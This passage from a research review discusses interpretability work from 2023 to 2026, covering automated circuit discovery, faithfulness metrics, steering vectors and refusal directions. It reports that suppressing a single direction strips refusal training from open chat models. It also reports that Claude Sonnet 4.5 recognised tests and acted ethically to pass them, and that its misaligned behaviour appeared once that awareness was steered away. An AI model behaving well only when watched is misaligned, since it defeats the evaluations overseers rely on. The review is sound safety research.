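Existing work fell far short of this. Greenblatt wrote that explanations usually performed worse than much smaller models, even though researchers had chosen the parts that were easiest to explain. His example was the study of curve detectors in an image network, which had recovered about 50% of the loss. That figure overstates how much was explained, because the early part of training brings by far the largest gains. If a model achieves half of its total improvement in the first 5% of its training, an explanation that recovers half of the improvement has matched only that first 5%. Greenblatt thought the curve detectors' true score was probably well below 10%.

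Greenblatt's standard depends on his claim that partial success would be of little use, but Shah's examples suggest otherwise. One doesn't need 200,000 pages to find out which fact a decision depends on. Greenblatt also exempted methods that look for one high-level property inside a model without explaining all the parts. But his comment about scores is hard to answer for the circuits in language models, and choosing the parts at random is a fairer test than the ones most of these studies used.

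### Segerie's second thoughts

Around the end of 2024, Segerie reviewed his claims and gave each a level of confidence. He had become more optimistic that interpretability could make progress, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods for controlling a model through its activations. Friends of his had tried something similar to the autoencoders without success, and he was surprised by how well the autoencoders worked. He now thought he had probably been wrong that interpretability would be dangerous to publish or would speed up AI development. He also thought it was a little too strong to say that detecting deception was "out of reach", though he still considered it much simpler to do without interpretability.

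He kept his main objection, which was that he could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal on a non-toy task, though he was less sure this would remain true. He also still thought too many junior researchers had gone into interpretability, and he was glad that ARENA, MATS and his own bootcamps had since broadened what they taught.

### Does the streetlight charge fit?

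Both critics suspected that researchers studied what was easy to explain. Casper, like Shlegeris before him, called this "streetlight interpretability", after the old joke about a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, though he knows he dropped them in the park. The criticism holds only if researchers chose their subjects because they were easy to explain, and if studying them doesn't help explain harder ones.

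Researchers often did choose what to study because it was easy to interpret, and said so, as in the studies of names and docstrings. Casper's two networks suggest what such choices can hide. One had a tidy mechanism that matched the rule behind its labels, and the other had apparently never learned the rule. If researchers studied and published only networks like the first, readers would think that networks were tidier than they are.

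The charge fits the glitch tokens badly, because nobody set out to find them. It is only partly right about Othello. The rules of the game made Nanda's answer easy to check, but he could not work it out from them. Researchers have good reason to prefer questions with checkable answers, which is different from preferring questions whose answers they can guess.

It is harder to say whether the work helps researchers understand larger models. One point in its favour is the apparent link between modular addition in tiny networks and addition in language models. Casper's challenge showed that causal scrubbing could work on a network its users had not chosen, though this network was also very small. By the second half of 2023, Shah and Nanda, who both defended interpretability, saw less value in further studies of simple algorithms. The streetlight charge, that researchers studied what was easy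 to study, is therefore strongest against newcomers who began another such study then, after the first examples had shown that such studies could succeed.

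## 2023 to 2026: circuits in GPT-2 small tested again

Two months after Casper asked for more automation, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) published *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which introduced ACDC, a method that automates part of the work of finding circuits. Several of them had found circuits by hand. Arthur Conmy had worked on Redwood's study of names, Stefan Heimersheim on the docstring circuit and Adrià Garriga-Alonso on causal scrubbing. ACDC finds the connections that matter for a task, but a person still has to work out what they do.

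### Automated discovery

ACDC treats a network as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLPs, with an edge from each node to every later one that reads its output. The graph for GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. The user supplies a threshold, prompts for the task and, as in Redwood's path patching, an altered version of each prompt.

1. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards through the graph.
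2. At each edge, it replaces the value that the edge carries with the value from the altered prompt.
3. It measures how much this changes the model's probabilities for the next token.
4. If the change is below the threshold, it removes the edge for good. Otherwise it puts the original value back.
5. The edges that remain at the end are the circuit.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which were in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand. These edges covered all five of the circuit's component types. The match was encouraging for both the circuit and ACDC, but it was not fully independent support, because Hanna and colleagues had used similar interventions.

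ACDC is slow because it has to run the model again for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated all the effects at once:

effect of an edge ≈ (altered value − original value) × gradient,

where the gradient is the rate at which the task score changes with the value on that edge. If the altered value is 2 higher and the score falls by 0.3 per unit, the estimated effect is −0.6. This takes two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, the calculation that finds gradients during training. The estimate assumes a straight line, so it goes wrong where the score levels off. Averaged over the test tasks, attribution patching still matched the known circuits better than ACDC did. Later versions average the gradient over several points between the original and the altered input.

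Both papers evaluated a tool by whether it found the circuits that people had already found. That is reasonable only if those circuits are correct.

### A direction that only seems to matter

Activation patching can replace a component's whole output or only the part along one direction. Patching one direction is more precise, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that it can mislead.

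Suppose one layer of a model holds two numbers. The first is 1 if the repeated name comes first in the sentence and −1 if it comes second, but no later part of the model uses it, so patching it alone has no effect. The second would strongly affect the output if it were not 0, but it is 0 on all normal text, so patching it alone only replaces 0 with 0. The model uses neither number for the task. Makelov and colleagues call the first kind disconnected and the second dormant.

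Now the experimenter patches along the diagonal, *v* = (1, 1)/√2, with the usual rule:

new activations = old activations + (*v* · source − *v* · old) *v*.

If the old activations are (−1, 0) and the source activations are (1, 0), the term in brackets is 0.71 − (−0.71) ≈ 1.41, and the new activations are (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second number has gone from 0 to 1, so the output changes as if the repeated name had moved. The patch has used the first number, which has no effect on the output, to activate a pathway that is inactive on normal text. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model stores the name's position in the direction *v*.

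This is a practical problem because researchers often use training to find the direction that changes the output most when patched, and this search favors this combination. Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small on the task with names. Patching a single direction in one MLP layer had a large effect, although patching the layer's whole output had very little. They found the same phenomenon in factual recall. They also gave a successful example, a direction for the position of the repeated name, found where Redwood's circuit suggested looking.

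Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Geiger had helped develop the method of training directions. The reply showed that even intuitive, desirable explanations can meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion, so applying it would rule out good explanations too. Wu and colleagues thought the examples from real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions, but they credited the original paper with moving the field forward.

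The reply is a good reason not to call every such direction an illusion, but it does not refute the arithmetic. A large effect from patching a trained direction is therefore not enough to show that the model normally uses that direction. Redwood's circuit is less exposed to this problem because the researchers replaced the outputs of whole heads.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

The circuit was more exposed on its main score, 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much such scores depend on the test. Chughtai and Saunders were independent researchers, and Miller worked at the non-profit FAR AI. They identified six choices that anyone testing a circuit has to make:

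- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
- which values to put in
- at which tokens to do so
- whether to destroy the original signal or restore it
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else.

Seven earlier studies, including those of names, docstrings and greater-than, had each used a different combination.

Redwood had described its circuit as connections between heads at particular words, but had tested it by ablating whole heads, replacing their outputs with averages. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections instead, which fits the description better, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when they used values from single altered sentences instead of averages, or when they ablated at every token. Scores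 rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages, and were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

The score even depended on whether one averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. The ratio of the averages is 2.25 / 2.5, or 90%. The average of the two ratios, 75% and 150%, is 112.5%. Redwood had used the ratio of averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the ratios. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. A few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero.

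The docstring circuit was just as sensitive to the ablation method. It performed much better when Miller and colleagues ablated edges using averages than when they used values from altered prompts. It performed poorly when they kept its heads active only at the tokens Heimersheim and Janiak had specified, which suggests that much of the computation happens at other tokens.

There is often no right choice of ablation, because different ablations test different things. Every sentence in the names task calls for a name. Replacing activations with their average across such sentences preserves that shared information, while replacing them with zeros destroys it. A circuit that still works when the rest of the model is set to zero must therefore include the components that make the model produce a name at all, which a circuit tested with averages can leave out.

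Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the parameters of a small transformer, so that researchers know the right circuit in advance. In one such model, an edge carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the edge's value with one from another input changes nothing, but replacing it with zero breaks the program. ACDC swaps values between inputs, so it left this edge out. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the right circuit, which made the omission look like a mistake. Miller and colleagues corrected the answer key and adapted two rival methods to work on edges, and all three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly. A method's score can therefore be too low or too high because of how it was tested.

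### Circuits as statistical hypotheses

A percentage also does not tell anyone how good is good enough. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a team mostly from Columbia University turned the ideal of a circuit into tests that a circuit can pass or fail. The strict tests are these:

- *Equivalence.* On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score. The team allowed a probability between 40% and 60%.
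- *Independence.* Once the circuit is gone, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- *Minimality.* Removing any edge should matter clearly more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr models | pass | pass | pass |
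| Induction heads, small model | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstrings, small model | fail | fail | pass |
| Names, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

Some of these failures were predictable. Redwood had already reported that its circuit had a lower average logit difference than the model, and a circuit that is usually a little worse than the model fails the equivalence test. The team also took its set-up from ACDC, so it tested the circuit for names with a different ablation from the one in the original study. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the researchers found no discrepancy, and they did not measure how often the tests miss one.

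The team then compared the circuits with random ones of various sizes. The names and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. A random selection of that size will usually lack something the task needs, so the researchers who made these circuits had clearly found important connections. They had also included unnecessary ones, since the team could remove about 20% of the edges from the names circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit without making either less faithful.

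A further result casts doubt on knock-out experiments. For both tasks in GPT-2 small, replacing values throughout the model with ones from altered prompts did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This did not happen when the replacement values were zeros. Severe damage from a knock-out therefore does not by itself show that a circuit is good, especially if the replacement values come from altered prompts.

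### Other models and stages of training

The original studies had left open whether their circuits recur in other models. Tigges and colleagues, including Michael Hanna, who had led the greater-than study, answered much of this question in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They tracked circuits for simple tasks, including the one with names, through 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

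The models acquired the abilities, and the kinds of attention heads behind them, after similar amounts of training regardless of size. The head performing a given function sometimes changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models often had the same types of component and the same algorithm.

This is the best evidence that the early circuits were not peculiar to one model. It supports the descriptions of what the heads do, such as finding the repeated name and copying the other one, much more than it supports any list of which heads do it. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the study compared circuits head by head and did not test whether the differences between them mattered. The study also used only simple tasks and models from one family, Pythia.

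### Does a tool find the same circuit twice?

In 2025 and 2026, other researchers tested whether rerunning one of the automated tools on slightly different data, or with different settings, produces the same circuit. They did not test Redwood's 26 heads.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. They applied attribution patching and its variants to GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, using the names task, the greater-than task and a task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges in both by the number in at least one. For example, two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an overlap of 50 / 150, or 33%.

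They first drew 100 new samples from the same prompts, with replacement, so that some prompts occurred several times and others not at all. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 56%. It was 79% with fresh sets of prompts and 80% with paraphrased prompts. They tentatively suggest that a circuit should have at least 80% overlap under resampling to be called stable.

Part of the variation comes from the model. Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small exactly, without the straight-line estimate, and the effect still varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. Estimates from attribution patching varied more, often by more than their average. The tool then keeps some edges and drops others, so a small difference in a score can change whether an edge is included in the circuit.

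Changing the settings changed the circuits even more. On the task with names in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one variant's circuit overlapped only 7% with the most typical circuit. But these circuits were tiny, and their output differed from the full model's on 69% to 82% of prompts. Because they did not reproduce the model's behaviour, their disagreement is weak evidence about whether good circuits would agree.

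Méloux and colleagues also distinguish instability from non-identifiability. Instability may come from a small sample or a poor estimate, and better methods could reduce it. A behaviour is non-identifiable if several explanations fit it equally well even with unlimited data. An earlier study by Méloux and others found non-identifiability in very small networks trained on logical functions, where they could list every candidate. Many circuits made no errors, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The later results for language models are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it.

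### Fifteen thousand ways to run an analysis

The largest experiment of this kind, reported in a preprint by a single researcher, covers one model and one task. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of GPT-2 small's behaviour on the task with names. Mahale varied the method of discovery, the ablation, the altered prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt format and the random sample, taking every option from published software. Mahale made the plan public before the main experiment began, with 20% disagreement set as the limit.

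One of the seven methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. In 8,279 of them, the rule for choosing a circuit's size found no acceptable circuit. The other 7,561 each gave a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short claim about whether early, middle or late layers dominate and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed.

Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two analyses picked at random lead to different claims. Suppose ten analysts study the same model, and four reach one conclusion, three a second and three a third. There are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs of analysts. The group of four contains 6 pairs that agree and each group of three contains 3, which makes 12. The other 33 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 33 / 45, or 0.73. In general, if *N* analyses give claim *c* a total of *n* times, the formula is

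flip rate = 1 − (sum of *n*(*n* − 1) over all claims) / (*N*(*N* − 1)).

Mahale's result was 73.2%, about the same as for the ten analysts. The most common claim was a distributed circuit in the early layers (41% of analyses), followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28%). If everyone had used the same metric, 59.4% of pairs would still have disagreed. The median edge overlap between two circuits was 4%.

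These figures need care because the circuits differed so much in size. A third of them had 10 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000, almost a third of the whole model. Even if a 10-edge circuit lies entirely within a 10,000-edge one, their overlap is 10 / 10,000, or 0.1%. Pairs with one circuit of each size make up about 18% of the total. Circuit size also affects the claim directly, because the claim includes the words "sparse" and "distributed".

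Mahale openly reports the effect of size. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits matched in size, so the tools did find something about the model. When Mahale also removed size from the claim, so that it only named the layers, circuits of equal size still disagreed in 27.1% of pairs. This second figure is more informative, since it exceeds the 20% limit even on the very coarse question of which third of the network does the work.

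The metric also influenced which circuits survived. The size rule rejected 78% of the analyses that used one metric and almost none of those that used another. Analyses using the second metric supplied just over half of the claims. Mahale has registered a replication on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the preprint appeared. Until someone does, the 73.2% figure applies to only one grid of options, and a different grid could give a very different result.

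### Different edges, same mechanism?

Two circuits with few edges in common may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task. The model receives a series of random words, such as "A B C D", then some others, then "A B C" again, and must predict "D". They varied only how common the words were in the training data. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, three for each combination of model and word frequency, with a mix of frequencies as one of the conditions.

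The circuits differed in their edges. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits extracted from words of the same frequency. But a circuit extracted from one sample did about as well on another, with 99.0% to 101.7% of the original accuracy. Circuits for rare words also mostly worked on common words, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's gain over the edges common to all five.

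A test that could not detect differences would also have given this result. To rule this out, the team trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and the same procedure detected the difference. The conclusion is therefore fairly strong for copying, and a smaller experiment on verbs suggested the same.

The results again depend on what counts as the circuit. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, even those that the tool removed. The edges shared by all conditions scored up to 85 percentage points higher under this method than when Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only those edges. But in Miller and colleagues' test of the circuit for names, moving from components to edges had raised the score, so researchers cannot correct for the difference with a simple rule. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on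 What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a related problem in models trained to write steps of proofs. Circuits from different models shared many attention heads, but only when the selection rule consistently broke ties between equally important heads in the same way.

Mahale replied to Bayat Makou and colleagues with a measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

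Mahale's circuits agreed on whether an example was right or wrong 60% of the time, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.015. Two people who guess the answers to yes-or-no questions agree about half the time, which gives a kappa of 0. Mahale concluded that the circuits were not interchangeable.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The smallest circuits were 51% accurate, about the same as guessing between two names, so they cannot be alternative ways of doing the task. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of examples. A low kappa there means that they make their few mistakes on different sentences, which could happen even if they share a mechanism.

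The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and used circuits that mostly worked, while Mahale varied the method and kept many circuits that did not work. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that ACDC recovered 79% to 99% of the accuracy of the four larger models, while an improved form of attribution patching, limited to as many edges as ACDC had used, recovered only 2% to 15%. Mahale relied on attribution methods, so some of the disagreement may come from circuits that had too few edges for those methods. An analyst who runs such a method once would have to test the resulting circuit to find out whether it has this problem.

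One remedy is to run the discovery tool on many random subsets of the prompts and keep only the components it selects consistently. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Certified Circuits*. On language tasks in GPT-2 small, including the names task, their circuits had up to 80% fewer edges with the same or better accuracy. Their guarantee covers small changes to the set of prompts, but not a change of ablation or metric, which caused much of the trouble in the other studies.

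### Redwood's account after the re-tests

A tool's instability is not evidence against a circuit that people found and checked by other means. Neither Méloux and colleagues nor Mahale repeated Redwood's experiments on the separate groups of heads, such as reversing the signal about the repeated name's position.

The direct re-tests do count against parts of the account. Besides failing strict tests, the circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs, according to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), whom Bayat Makou and colleagues cite. Franco and colleagues (2026), whom they also cite, traced circuits prompt by prompt in GPT-2 small and two other models, and found different families of circuits for different sentence templates. A name-mover head could keep its general role while receiving quite different signals, and an average over 15 templates hides such differences.

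Some of the same heads also seem to be used in other tasks. In a 2024 study of GPT-2 medium by Merullo and colleagues, as reported by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the circuit for names shared about 78% of its heads with a circuit for a question about the colours of objects. Together with the results across training and scale, this is good evidence for Redwood's description of what the main heads do. The evidence for the exact list of heads and connections is much weaker, and the 87% does not measure how much of the behaviour Redwood explained.

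## 2023 to 2026: steering vectors and the refusal direction

A steering vector can change what a model writes even if nobody knows which heads and connections produce the behaviour. Nanda had edited the Othello network's internal board by adding a direction to its activations. Later in 2023, two teams with ties to MATS showed that adding directions in a similar way could change the tone, topic and apparent attitudes of language models. The technique has lasted, although it still fails on many inputs. Researchers have also had to revise the simplest explanation of why it works.

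### Subtracting one average from another

As with cheerful and gloomy sentences, a researcher can steer a model towards positive film reviews by adding a multiple of the difference between two averages, both taken at one layer:

new activations = old activations + α × (positive average − negative average).

A negative α should make the text more negative instead.

Averaging helps because irrelevant differences between reviews can cancel out. Suppose each review has only two activations. The positive reviews have (4, 1) and (2, 3), and the negative ones have (1, 3) and (−1, 1). The averages are (3, 2) and (0, 2), so the steering vector is (3, 0). The second activation, which may reflect something irrelevant such as a review's length, cancels out. Using only the first review of each kind would have given (3, −2), and adding that vector would have changed the second activation too.

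### "Love" minus "Hate"

The method that first became popular on the forums used a single pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on the words "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. The unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but when they added a multiple of the difference to its activations, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

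They described how they had selected this example. They showed the best of the first three results for each demonstration, and left out one of their twelve best vectors because its first three results were unimpressive. They also published failures, including an hour spent trying and failing to find a vector that made the model write in French.

Their larger tests depended less on selection. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer, over 90% of the model's texts mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% normally. They also asked two newer models to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. For Llama 3, steering raised the success rate from 42% to 67% on negative reviews, but only from 14% to 27% on positive ones. For OPT, the older of the two, the rate rose from 45% to 56% on negative reviews and from 18% to 43% on positive ones. Steering also made the text 1.5 to 3 times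 less fluent by their measure. A rival method turned 63% of positive reviews negative with OPT, but damaged fluency far more.

Turner and one co-author were independent researchers, and another, Ulisse Mini, gave MATS as his affiliation. The others worked at non-profits, a university and Anthropic. This makes the result community-produced, but the idea was older. Turner and colleagues pointed out that researchers had added a "smile" direction to image generators in 2016. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues used a classifier to push a language model's activations towards a chosen attribute. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues extracted "steering vectors" from a language model, though they had to run an optimisation procedure for each one.

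Kenneth Li, who had led the original Othello study, and his colleagues also independently developed a method for making models answer more truthfully. They shifted the outputs of selected attention heads along the line between the averages for true and false statements. In December 2023, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) cited work on steering for loving text, truthful answers and functions such as naming a country's capital. It proposed subtracting the average over a sample of training text, so that researchers would not need examples of the opposite property.

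Turner's team mainly added convenience. Their method suited newcomers well because it needed two prompts and no training, and anyone who could run the model could try a new vector within minutes.

### Hundreds of pairs

Nina Panickssery began working on steering in the summer of 2023 as a MATS participant mentored by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, her post, describes a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The same vector changed how well the model avoided common misconceptions, which suggested that sycophancy and some kinds of untruthfulness share a direction.

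*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) developed this into a general method and used it on chat models, which companies had already trained to follow instructions and behave safely.

1. Take a multiple-choice question with answers A and B, one of which shows the behaviour.
2. Make two copies of it, one ending in each letter.
3. Subtract the activations at one letter from those at the other.
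4. Average the differences over hundreds of questions.
5. Add a multiple of this average to the activations at every token after the user's prompt.

The paper lists Anthropic as Panickssery's employer, but she began the research in the programme, so it still counts as work the community produced with a laboratory mentor.

The researchers tested seven behaviours and compared steering against a system prompt, an instruction telling the model how to behave throughout a conversation. Each score below is the average probability, over 50 new questions, that Llama 2 13B gave to the answer showing the behaviour. Corrigibility here means accepting changes to oneself, and myopic reward means preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later.

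| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt only | Vector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

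The vector alone scored higher than the prompt alone on four behaviours and lower on three. Using both gave the highest score on five, so adding steering usually improved on prompting alone. Steering did not help with sycophancy in this test, although the vector made the smaller Llama 2 7B agree enthusiastically with a user who proposed eating only dessert. Panickssery and colleagues admitted that better prompts might have scored higher.

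They also compared steering with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the behaviour. Fine-tuning took ten minutes on two graphics processors, whereas making a steering vector took less than five minutes on one. For three of the seven behaviours, steering could push a fine-tuned model further in both directions. Fine-tuning for sycophancy on multiple-choice questions did not carry over to open-ended ones, but steering did. The comparison may have favoured steering, because the researchers had not tried to find the best settings for fine-tuning.

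They concluded that steering did little damage to the model's general abilities, but their own figures show more damage from subtracting the hallucination vector. On a test of general knowledge with two options per question, it reduced the average probability of the right answer from 0.63 to 0.57. Guessing would score 0.50, so the model lost almost half of its lead over guessing. Most of the other vectors did less harm, and some slightly improved the score. Larger multiples of the vectors made the text visibly worse.

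Some results suggested that the vectors corresponded to something the model already represented. A vector taken from Llama 2 before its chat training also worked on the chat model. A vector taken from layer 13 also worked when the team added it at other layers, until its effect dropped steeply around layer 17.

### An average can hide the failures

If a behaviour corresponds to one direction that has the same meaning in every context, adding the vector should shift the model's behaviour the same way on every input. Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), using Panickssery's method on 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Most of the team were academics at University College London.

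They measured the logit difference between the answer that showed the behaviour and the one that did not, at seven values of α from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to these measurements and called its slope the steerability. If the logit difference rises from 1 to 3 as α goes from −1 to 1, the slope is 1. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of the intended effect. Four inputs with slopes of 2, 1, 1 and −1 average 0.75, which looks like success even though the vector had the opposite effect on one of them.

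Every dataset had a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Among Panickssery's seven behaviours, corrigibility had a high median slope, while myopic reward had a low one and its inputs fell into two clusters. Earlier papers had mostly reported averages, which don't show this variation.

The multiple-choice format caused part of this variation. Tan and colleagues had already applied the usual remedy, balancing the training questions so that the wanted answer was A as often as B. The vectors still worked better towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. In datasets with "Yes" and "No" answers, those words made a difference too. These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets but very little in others.

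The team then added instructions encouraging or discouraging the behaviour to the prompt, and steered with vectors made without those instructions. Vectors that had worked before mostly still worked, but less well on average, especially with Qwen. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a drawback because people want to steer models towards behaviour the models do not already show.

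Some of the original findings held up when an outside team, Tan and colleagues, repeated the method on Llama 2 and extended it to a second model. They confirmed that the same layer of Llama 2 was best for many behaviours, and found that datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other. They also showed that the method's average success is a poor guide to its effect on a particular input.

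### Why some behaviours resist

Tan and colleagues suggested several reasons why they could not steer some behaviours. The datasets might be bad, the model might not represent the behaviour as a direction, or one label might cover several behaviours that the model treats separately. In his Tübingen master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested 36 datasets on Llama 2 7B and looked for signs of unreliable steering in the activations.

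One sign was disagreement between the pairs. Each pair of answers gives a difference *d*, and the steering vector *v* is the average of these differences. The cosine similarity

(*d* · *v*) / (|*d*| |*v*|)

is 1 if *d* points exactly the same way as *v*, and 0 if they are at right angles. The two pairs of film reviews above have differences of (3, −2) and (3, 2). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with it. Differences of (3, −8) and (3, 8) have the same average but a cosine similarity of only 0.35. A researcher who looked only at the steering vector could not tell the two cases apart. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences agreed more closely.

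Steering was also more reliable when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concluded that steering becomes unreliable when a straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. His evidence is a set of correlations in one model on multiple-choice questions, so it does not prove that this is the cause. But researchers can easily check the separation before they rely on a vector.

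He also made vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. They pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well. This is some evidence against the idea that each behaviour has one true direction, which a good method would recover from any suitable set of examples.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and both beat simple steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. There is little reason to steer a model if a prompt can produce the desired text.

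Even so, *Playing Devil's Advocate*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, calls Panickssery's method the standard way to reduce sycophancy and uses it as a baseline. The paper compares it with ready-made vectors for sceptical personas, which were not trained on examples of sycophancy. In two models, these vectors achieved much of the same reduction and, unlike Panickssery's method, preserved accuracy when the user was right. Her sycophancy vector may therefore partly represent agreement in general, including with correct statements.

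### How many refusal directions?

Developers train chat models to refuse many harmful requests. In a 2024 paper that began in MATS under Nanda, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues claimed that a single direction mediates this behaviour in 13 open chat models. Suppressing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

The two experiments support each other, because damage to the model could explain why suppressing the direction stopped refusals but not why adding it caused them. The claim was also easy to test. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses it as an example of a claim about a mechanism that predicts what an intervention will do. The finding also means that developers who publish a model's parameters cannot count on refusal training to restrain everyone who downloads them.

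Wollschläger and colleagues reported in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) that several independent directions, and whole cones of directions, can control refusal. This doesn't invalidate the original experiments, but it undermines the simplest interpretation of them, that a model represents refusal as one quantity along one direction. Braun's seven sets of vectors suggest a similar conclusion for other behaviours.

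Another revision came from *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), which criticises Panickssery's method for not taking into account how much of a behaviour is already present. If two texts have cheerfulness values of 0 and 3 along some direction, adding the same α of 2 gives 2 and 5, so one text becomes mildly cheerful and the other very cheerful. An affine function is a linear one plus a constant, like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, where zero on one scale is not zero on the other. In this account a direction still matters, but a researcher also has to know which point on it counts as neutral.

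So there is good evidence that directions influence refusal, but much less that refusal has a unique direction or that adding it has a fixed effect. Turner and colleagues had been fairly careful in concluding from their own results that steering showed a direction was causally involved in what the model writes, "at least in the limited set of contexts examined".

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

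Prompting is a weak remedy when the problem is that a model has noticed it is being tested. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2025, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and then chose the most ethical action to pass them.

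A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic made a steering vector for awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%, so the model's perfect score had been misleading. Anthropic learned this before it released the model.

The 8% is harder to interpret than the 0%. Google DeepMind writes that the steering only partly solved the problem, so the model may still have recognised some tests, and its rate could be higher without that awareness. But the vector might also have caused some of the bad behaviour by disturbing the model in other ways. Panickssery's knowledge test shows that steering can have side effects, and Tan's results show that a vector can encode more than the concept it is labelled with. Google DeepMind says a core difficulty of such work is verifying that a change in behaviour comes from the model's awareness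 and is not a side effect.

The natural control is to add vectors of similar size that are unrelated to testing. If these also raised the rate to 8%, the experiment would show only that disturbed models behave worse. The explanation about test awareness would be much stronger if the rate stayed near 0%. It also helps to check whether the steered model still answers coherently and completes ordinary tasks.

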